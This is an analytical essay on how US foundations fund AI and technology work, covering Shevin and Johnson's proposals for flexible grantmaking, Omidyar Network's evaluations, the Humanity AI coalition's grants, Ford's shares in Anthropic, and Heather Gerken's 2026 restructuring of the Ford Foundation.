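A program officer could follow the advice on agendas at the next workshop. The method of working back from an ideal future is harder to apply. It helps a county that can decline to buy a tool, but helps less when companies change the job market or the news without asking anyone.

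The 2025 essay also makes refusal look easier than it is by describing AI systems as "pattern-matching and fill-in-the-blank machines". That description is hard to reconcile with Shevin's later research. Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, drew on interviews with 40 people, including Lori McGlinchey of Ford, and noted AI's rapid gains in writing code and carrying out multi-step tasks. One interviewee complained of a "missing middle" because those who expect AI to be a huge deal work on existential risks, while those who work on fairness mostly think that AI "isn't very good". The same complaint could be made about the 2025 essay.

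### Tools made for certainty

Shevin and Johnson (2026) argue in *Funders Must Rethink How to Lead Through Tech-Inflected Uncertainty* that funders treat society like a machine when they make grants. Funders assume that people can understand a system by studying its parts, that a given action will have a predictable effect, and that only measurable things count. But social systems react to attempts to change them, and nobody can neatly measure trust or power. A target may also stop making sense when the situation changes. Shevin and Johnson say generative AI adds to the difficulty by offering a single tidy answer where there is real doubt.

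They propose a replacement for each of the main habits they criticize:

| Usual practice | What Shevin and Johnson propose |
|---|---|
| Judge a proposal by the problem it will solve, by when and with what resources | Look at how the work fits with that of others heading in the same direction |
| Approve a theory of change at the start: if the grantee does X, Y will follow | Agree on a direction and let the strategy develop as grantees compare what they see |
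| Hold grantees to fixed targets | Set provisional goals and drop them when they get in the way of learning |
| Fund separate projects, with each grantee dealing mainly with the funder | Pay for ties among grantees and help them understand one another's terms |
| Collect written reports on what each grant achieved | Have grantees share lessons directly, and watch what is changing now |

Shevin and Johnson list five kinds of change to watch for. New ways of describing an issue may spread, new alliances may form, and small practices may catch on without help. Engineers or agencies may adopt new technical defaults. Information may start to reach people who lacked it, which can shift power. Shevin and Johnson would keep goals and theories of change as rough guides, since these help people see how their work relates to that of others.

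The essay describes no actual grant made this way, but the Minnesota case suggests what one could look like. Suppose a foundation wants to help four community groups that oppose risk scores for children. Usually, each group would apply alone, promise perhaps ten workshops and one policy change within two years, and report at the end. Under the proposed method, the foundation and the groups would agree on a direction, such as ending the use of data to label children as future offenders. The foundation would pay for each group's work and for regular meetings with parents and officials. If the groups learned after six months that most of the data came from schools, they could turn to the school boards without renegotiating their targets. The program officer would look for signs of progress, such as officials consulting parents before buying software or a second county copying the arrangement.

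The groups would be freer to respond to what they learn, but the foundation would find it harder to tell a sensible change of plan from a failure.

### Experience and evidence

Johnson and Shevin base their claim that funders have asked only reactive questions on their own experience, and they cite no survey or foundation strategy. The claim has at least one clear exception. Omidyar Network, a US funder and investor, began an initiative called The Tech We Want in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Intention 2 Impact's *Learning from the Process and Outcomes of Funding Collective Action* describes the initiative's aim as an alternative to the technology sector's "extractive models", which is close to what Johnson and Shevin ask for.

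The 2026 essay bases its case against fixed plans on theory. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in the 1970s that social problems are not suited to this kind of problem-solving, and the essay quotes Indy Johar's warning that goals can make systems brittle. Neither argument is based on a comparison of grants with and without fixed targets. Shevin and Johnson know from long practice what proposals and reports look like, but that experience can't show that their alternative works better.

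Their best evidence is the Minnesota case, which comes from people who took part in it. Shevin told the story in 2022 with Marika Pfefferkorn and Aasim Shabazz of the Twin Cities Innovation Alliance. In that version, residents first refused the data-sharing agreement that the model needed, and the coalition and officials worked on rebuilding trust after the agreement had collapsed. The 2025 version gives more credit to months of patient translation. If the earlier order is right, a campaign with a definite goal deserves much of the credit, which doesn't fit well with their view that funders should hold goals loosely.

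The 2022 version supports their complaint about isolated grants. A local family foundation paid for community engagement in the county while a national nonprofit paid for the predictive model, and the two efforts ran separately. If the funders had talked to each other, they might have foreseen the conflict.

The interviews in *AI and Democracy* provide broader evidence, although the sample leaned heavily toward funders concerned with near-term harm. The Packard Foundation commissioned them, and Shevin's two co-authors work there. Most interviewees wanted more in-person meetings, but some were warier. One said that the community "often mistakes convening for influence" and that an executive director could not build anything at scale while constantly traveling to events. Another thought that funders' emphasis on collaboration had led to groupthink and reduced the money reaching good organizations.

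Shevin heard these warnings in 2025, before the second essay came out. The essay addresses groupthink by calling for people to coordinate without having to agree, but it does not address the demands on time and money, which fall hardest on small grantees.

### What a board could ask for

Shevin and Johnson acknowledge that a program officer has to tell the foundation what it spent money on and what the money did, but they don't explain how a board should judge that report once the targets are gone. Their five signs are too easy to find. New alliances, for example, form all the time, and an officer who paid for the meetings has every reason to call those alliances progress.

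A board could require staff to follow a fixed process instead of reaching a fixed result. Staff would write down at the start what they expected to happen and what would make them stop. They would review this on set dates and record the reason for each change of course, so that an outsider could later judge those reasons. The board could also require evidence that others can verify, such as a county's new purchasing rules.

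In *Artificial Intelligence and Philanthropy*, Coffman summarizes Michael Quinn Patton's related proposal to make the ability to adapt to shocks a standard for judging both grantees and foundations. Patton distinguishes adaptation from capitulation, which is useful for a board whose staff keep changing their plans, but an organization could meet his standard without helping anyone.

Omidyar Network has tried a looser kind of review. After spending more than $8 million on The Tech We Want between 2021 and 2024, it hired the consultancy Intention 2 Impact to evaluate the initiative. The evaluators read strategy documents, traced how the plan had changed, interviewed grantees, partners and staff, and developed measures for later use. This is a sensible way to find out why an initiative changed course, but it is weaker for judging whether the money did much good, because everyone interviewed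 had some connection to the initiative.

Shevin still supports some forms of measurement, and joins colleagues in calling for independent measurement of AI's effects on jobs, elections and discrimination, because AI companies now define most of the tests. This differs from setting a target for each grant, but once such figures exist, a board could reasonably ask whether years of grants had changed them.

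### Continuity with the Catalyst Fund

The advice extends what the Catalyst Fund paid for, since its university network and pooled fund were both ways of connecting people, but it breaks with how Ford justified the spending. Toomey had expected technology to follow the path of public interest law if funders paid for similar institutions, and the 2026 essay rejects this if-then reasoning. Shevin and Johnson mention their own work on public interest technology when they describe funders who support loosely connected grantees one at a time. This reads as self-criticism, but they don't name any Catalyst Fund grant that went wrong.

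Such ties can depend on grants, as they did in the fund's university network. Funders struggle with them too. Elder, of the Siegel Family Endowment, told Bridgespan Group that he belonged to four to six groups of AI funders, and that many of these groups rushed to give out money without enough agreement on their goals. He thought Humanity AI, a coalition that includes Ford, worked better because its members shared a clear goal.

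### Omidyar Network's lessons

In December 2023, Omidyar Network committed $30 million to work on generative AI. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that the network wanted to put immediate risks ahead of existential ones and bring more people into the debate. A year later, the network's *Three important lessons we’re applying to our new tech-focused strategy* (2024) drew on six years of its grants and investments, including those outside AI. It concluded that a wider range of people should fund, make and govern technology, that investors, governments and public narratives can all push companies toward better choices, and that foundations need to work together.

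Sabarre, Bennett and Chavez-Varela (2025), in *Philanthropy as Risk Capital*, drew on the evaluation of The Tech We Want, consultations with 29 outside stakeholders and early experience from the generative AI portfolio. They argued that foundations should take risks for the public good and openly share what they learn, or their bold bets will stay isolated. Nina Sabarre is chief executive of Intention 2 Impact, the firm that did the evaluation. In its newsletter, *I2I's Heart-2-Heart on Responsible Tech @ SXSW*, the firm recommended long-term, flexible funding and more investment in people and networks.

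Much of this matches Shevin and Johnson's advice, especially on trust, networks and patience, but Omidyar Network uses more kinds of pressure. In 2024 it led a group of philanthropies that bought a stake in Anthropic, an AI company, hoping to help hold it to its social commitments. It also reported that five pension funds managing more than $1 trillion now require strong labor standards in their private equity investments. Outsiders can check changes like that one, although Omidyar Network does not show how much its own money contributed. Shevin and Johnson say little about investors or regulation, which may matter more than good relationships when a company does not want to cooperate.

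Johnson republished the second essay in a newsletter, *Untangled*. No funder seems to have published a direct reply to either essay. The Siegel interview with Bridgespan comes closest to a counterargument, though it does not mention them. In it, Elder urged funders to "get more technical" and to build and experiment themselves. His colleague Knight said funders should work out what AI is before they write a strategy for it, because otherwise they can't know where they could usefully intervene.

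## AI funding and the reorganization of Ford's programs, 2023 to 2026

While Shevin criticized technology funders from outside, Lori McGlinchey directed the program Shevin had left. McGlinchey came to Ford in 2014 from the Open Society Foundations, the philanthropy George Soros founded, where she funded work on US media and internet policy, government accountability and investigative journalism.

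According to her Ford Foundation biography, she led grantmaking on broadband access and free expression as a senior program officer. She also funded challenges to surveillance by companies and governments, to the harvesting of personal data, and to predictive software that discriminates. Toomey and Sweeney wrote about much the same harms in 2022, so the program's later statements on AI continued an existing concern.

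McGlinchey became director no later than April 2025, when the Ford Foundation listed her at the head of a team of eleven. The biography does not date the promotion. Mehwish Ansari, Erin Simpson and Chancellar Williams were program officers, Michael Brennan was senior program officer, and Matt Mitchell managed cybersecurity work. The foundation also listed Toomey as director of the Catalyst Fund. But the list still included Shevin, who had left by then, so it is weak evidence that Toomey and Brennan were still there. Whether either works at Ford now is unconfirmed.

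The program was still hiring in the summer of 2026. The Ford Foundation took applications until July 6 for a fellow in AI and philanthropy, who would report to the director of Technology and Society. It preferred candidates with experience of "organizational transition". The foundation announced such a transition three months later.

### Two coalitions

AI was once a small part of the program's stated aims. Ford Foundation's *U.S. and International Strategy*, which seems to date from the Catalyst Fund's years, mentions AI alongside facial recognition as a technology that needs rules. Most of the document concerns broadband, net neutrality, privacy, surveillance and biased algorithms. The program then had an annual budget of $14 million and 118 grantees.

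In November 2023, ten foundations announced that they were putting more than $200 million into AI work in the public interest. They timed the announcement, Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, for the day on which Vice President Kamala Harris set out five areas of need:

- protecting democracy and people's rights
- using AI for innovations that improve people's lives
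- giving workers a say in how AI affects their jobs
- making AI models and companies more transparent and accountable
- supporting international rules

It is unclear how much of the $200 million was new. The foundations described their examples as "ongoing work", and Darren Walker, then Ford's president, said that Harris's plans built on years of work by groups Ford already supported.

Humanity AI, also a coalition of ten foundations, followed in October 2025 with a larger commitment of $500 million over five years. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the protection of artists, work and personal security. Members planned to coordinate their own grants first, then pool money in 2026 in a fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors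 manages. The $500 million therefore seems to include grants that members make separately. The coalition's announcements do not give Ford's share, but an equal split would be $10 million a year for each foundation.

Six foundations belong to both the 2023 group and Humanity AI: Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Kapor, Mozilla and Omidyar Network. The Open Society Foundations and Democracy Fund were in the 2023 group but are not among Humanity AI's founders. Mellon and Doris Duke, which support the humanities, and Lumina, which works on higher education, joined for Humanity AI. The aims also changed. Humanity AI has separate areas for artists and education, omits the 2023 group's aim on international rules, and supports only work based in the United States.

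### The first grants

In May 2026 the coalition announced its first pooled grants. The total in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* combines $8 million for named recipients with $10 million for an open call that had not yet begun. Ten organizations received $500,000 each. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, received its grant for policy research on how to hold those who develop and use AI accountable for its effects on labor, climate and government. The Distributed AI Research Institute will connect researchers working from within communities, and the Pulitzer Center will train and equip journalists who report on AI.

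The largest award, $3 million, went to AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society, where Shevin's co-author Johnson used to work. The project studies how communities can have a say in the creation and use of AI, starting with meetings in public libraries. Seven months after the launch, the named awards totaled 1.6 percent of the $500 million pledge, not counting any grants members had made on their own.

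One recipient is the Partnership on AI, a forum for companies, academics, journalists and civil society groups. McGlinchey's biography lists her on its board. The press release quotes her welcoming the grantees but does not mention her board seat. It also does not identify who chose the recipients, so there is no evidence that she influenced the award. A sentence disclosing the seat would still have helped, especially because Ford funds public interest technology, and Washington and Cheung had asked people in that field to be more open about conflicts of interest.

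Humanity AI (2026) opened the $10 million call to US nonprofits on September 10, with applications due on October 21. Communities must lead the projects, which must concern education, work and the economy, or the arts and humanities. The list omits democracy and personal security, which were among the coalition's areas at its launch. The call invites people who have not seen themselves as having a part in shaping AI, and it covers efforts to challenge AI as well as to build it. Beth Goldberg, the coalition's executive director, wanted to see a better future "with AI or without it". In 2025 Johnson and Shevin complained that funders showed little interest in helping communities refuse a technology, and this call at least makes such work eligible.

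### McGlinchey's reasons

McGlinchey argued in the May release that people's tolerance for unchecked technology was giving way to "a demand for greater agency", and that fundamental rights must therefore become part of technology's "design, deployment, and governance". She called this a "generational moment" for foundations to pool their money.

Applied to software that screens job applicants, the principle in her statement would require the company that designs it to check for unequal treatment before selling it. The employer that uses it would also have to respect applicants' rights, perhaps by telling them about the software and letting them contest a rejection. Legislators would have to make these duties binding, and workers would have a say in whether the employer used the software at all.

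McGlinchey did not go into this detail, and she named no law or penalty. The program's strategy is more specific about the law, calling for enforceable rules against bias, censorship and surveillance, and for technologists who can help civil society and government make those rules work. *Program Officer*, a Ford Foundation job notice for the team, adds technical standards and public understanding. McGlinchey's statement gives companies the least attention, although they make most design decisions.

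The release cites Pew Research Center surveys to support her claim about public demand. In June 2025, half of US adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and in another survey 55 percent wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. These figures show unease, but they are weaker support for the particular grants, because someone who wants more control may want a way to switch AI off on a phone rather than a meeting at the library.

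The 2023 announcement, the May release and the September call do not discuss catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems or someone using one to kill on a large scale. The 2023 announcement comes closest, mentioning threats to "national and international security" without explaining them. The omission doesn't show what McGlinchey thinks of the risk. Walker and the venture capitalist Hemant Taneja, neither of whom was on the program's staff, used more alarming language in a Washington Post op-ed. They wrote of "a perilous moment" in *AI changes everything. We need new guardrails to survive it. And soon*.

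The omission has a practical side because the September call gives priority to open-weight and open-source models for projects that rely on AI. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. That suits a community group that doesn't want to depend on a company, and it fits the program's long support for open-source software. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and people can remove the safeguards. A funder that worried about catastrophic misuse would have to weigh these risks against the benefits, at least for the most capable models. For a small project in a school or museum, the benefits probably far outweigh the risks.

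### Shares in Anthropic

Ford also owns shares in Anthropic, one of the companies that its grantees want to hold to account. It bought them together with Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, and leaders of Ford and Omidyar Network defended the purchase in a May 2024 article in the Observer. They wrote as people who manage "both our grants and our capital" and did not mention the Technology and Society program.

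They gave several reasons. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to balance its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. It trains its chatbot, Claude, to follow a written set of principles, some taken from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They also expected the market to grow to $1.3 trillion within a decade and thought investors who cared about the public should buy in early.

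The first two reasons show that Anthropic had made commitments, but not that the foundations could enforce them. Amazon had invested $4 billion and Google $2 billion, while the foundations did not disclose what they had paid or report any concession from Anthropic. The article also credits Anthropic with technology that guards against implicit bias, but cites no test of it.

Some of Ford's money goes to people who take a much harsher view of the industry. The pooled fund it helped create supports AI Now and the Distributed AI Research Institute, and TechEquity received its $500,000 to hold technology companies accountable for the consequences of their actions. The Observer article treats cooperation and opposition as compatible. It describes civil society as "walking in lockstep with tech leaders" and, in the same sentence, praises the Algorithmic Justice League for pressing the US tax agency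 to stop requiring facial recognition. That campaign is a poor example of walking in lockstep, because it succeeded by opposing a technology already in use.

Ford could defend owning shares in Anthropic while funding critics of AI companies. Anthropic may listen to a shareholder when it would not listen to a campaigner, and a strict rule could raise the value of its shares if it forced less careful rivals to spend more on safety. But a rule could also cut Anthropic's profits, and then a grantee's success would cost Ford money. The loss would probably be trivial beside Ford's endowment. The harm to grantees' credibility might be larger, since an AI company under criticism could point out that its critics' funder owns part of a competitor. Publishing the size of the stake, and what the foundations had asked of Anthropic, would address most of these concerns.

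### Heather Gerken's strategy

Heather Gerken, a constitutional lawyer and former dean of Yale Law School, succeeded Walker as president and announced a new strategy on October 22, 2026. Pollard (2026) reported in *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers* that Gerken sees autocracy and inequality as reinforcing each other. She argues that Ford's other work, on climate, equality and marginalized communities, depends on the rule of law and working elections and will "fall apart" if they fail.

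Much of the technology program's record fits this argument. The prison phone limits that Toomey and Sweeney described needed a functioning regulator, and someone wrongly rejected by an algorithm needs a court that will hear the case. But the argument does not determine how to divide the money. If every cause depends on democracy, the same reasoning could justify moving funds from almost any specialized program to elections and courts, or leaving them where they are.

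Walker's last overhaul, in 2015, gave the technology team an area of its own. His letter, which the Ford Foundation published, listed six areas, and The NonProfit Times' *Ford Foundation Unveils 7-Point Funding Realignment* (2026) gives the seven that Gerken chose. Matching them by subject is only approximate:

| Walker's areas, 2015 | Nearest of Gerken's areas, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Civic Engagement and Government | Protecting Democratic Governance and the Rule of Law |
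| Creativity and Free Expression | Defending Information as a Public Good, in part |
| Gender, Ethnic, and Racial Justice | Accelerating Gender Equality; Advancing Racial Justice |
| Inclusive Economies | Building Just and Inclusive Economies |
| Internet Freedom | None by name |
| Youth Opportunity and Learning | None by name |
| None by name | Securing Safety, Justice, and Fairness; Fostering Global Cooperation |

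Ford may continue its technology work even without a dedicated technology area. Walker told grantees in 2015 that a field missing from his list would not necessarily lose support. Gerken did not make that promise, but she has called her own plan "an evolution, not a revolution" (Lake, 2026, *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015*). Ford will publish detailed strategies for the seven areas during 2027, and Pollard does not place technology or AI under any of them.

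The most likely place for part of the program is Defending Information as a Public Good, whose purpose, according to Luttig (2026) in *The Ford Foundation and Its President Heather Gerken Answer America’s Call*, is an information and media environment that strengthens democracy. The technology program had long called the internet a public good, and disinformation was already among its concerns. Predictive policing fits better with safety and justice, and AI at work with inclusive economies. Splitting the program this way could bring technical knowledge to more of the foundation, as the tech fellows were meant to do, but it could also leave nobody responsible for shared problems such as open-source maintenance, which isn't mainly about information, policing or jobs.

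From January 2027, program staff across Ford will move into three temporary units. One will design the new strategies, another will keep grants going during the transition, and a third will close down the work that Ford is ending. That would include McGlinchey's staff, but Ford has not announced which staff will join which unit, or that the Technology and Society program is closing. Gerken told Pollard that pausing grants "would be a sin at a moment like this". Nick Turner, the executive vice president for programs, said it was too early to say which of more than 2,300 grantees would lose money.

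A Ford spokesperson estimated that grants would total $700 million in 2027, though that could rise. The NonProfit Times puts Ford's grants and other gifts at an average of $973 million a year. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so the gap isn't proof of a cut, but grantees have reason to ask about it.

### Rules for flexible grants

The strategy also changes the kind of grant Ford makes. General operating support lets an organization spend a grant on any of its work, including rent, salaries and unforeseen problems. On November 12, 2026, the foundation said at least half of its annual program grantmaking budget would go to such support, in grants lasting three to five years. If the budget matched the $700 million estimated for 2027, that would be at least $350 million a year.

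From 2028, Ford will also spend 5 percent of its program budget on strengthening organizations themselves. It calls this an eightfold increase, which implies the current share is about 0.6 percent. Some of this money will go to outside groups that give nonprofits legal help, financial advice and digital security. Digital security was already part of the technology team's work, and it is the only part of that work the November announcement names.

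The rules replace a separate program, Building Institutions and Networks (BUILD), which Walker launched in 2015 after grantees complained that project grants stifled them. BUILD gave nonprofits five-year grants of about $2 million to more than $10 million, along with help from consultants and meetings with other grantees. Ford had spent $1.9 billion of the $2 billion committed when it decided to end the program, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$2 Billion Later, Ford Scraps Its Institution-Building Program*. Ford promised to pay the remaining grants in full and said that former BUILD grantees could receive either a new grant from another program or a final one to help them adjust.

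BUILD mattered a good deal to technology groups. The program's strategy page listed 27 BUILD grantees with a budget of $38 million, nearly three times the program's own annual budget, though it does not give the period this covers. Turner told Pollard that Ford was building BUILD's approach into all of its grantmaking. Monique Curry-Mims, who runs the consultancy Civic Capital, was less sure. She said in Devex's *The Ford Foundation’s BUILD initiative is over but its influence isn’t* that she hoped the change would turn out well but knew "the way that this sector typically trends".

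A fixed minimum partly addresses her worry, because outsiders can check it if Ford publishes the yearly figures. When it announced the rule, Ford did not say what share of its money already goes to multiyear general support, so it is hard to tell how much will change. The minimum also applies to the foundation's whole program budget, not to each field, so Ford could meet it by giving flexible grants to voting rights and racial justice groups while giving organizations that work on AI or open-source software only project grants or nothing.
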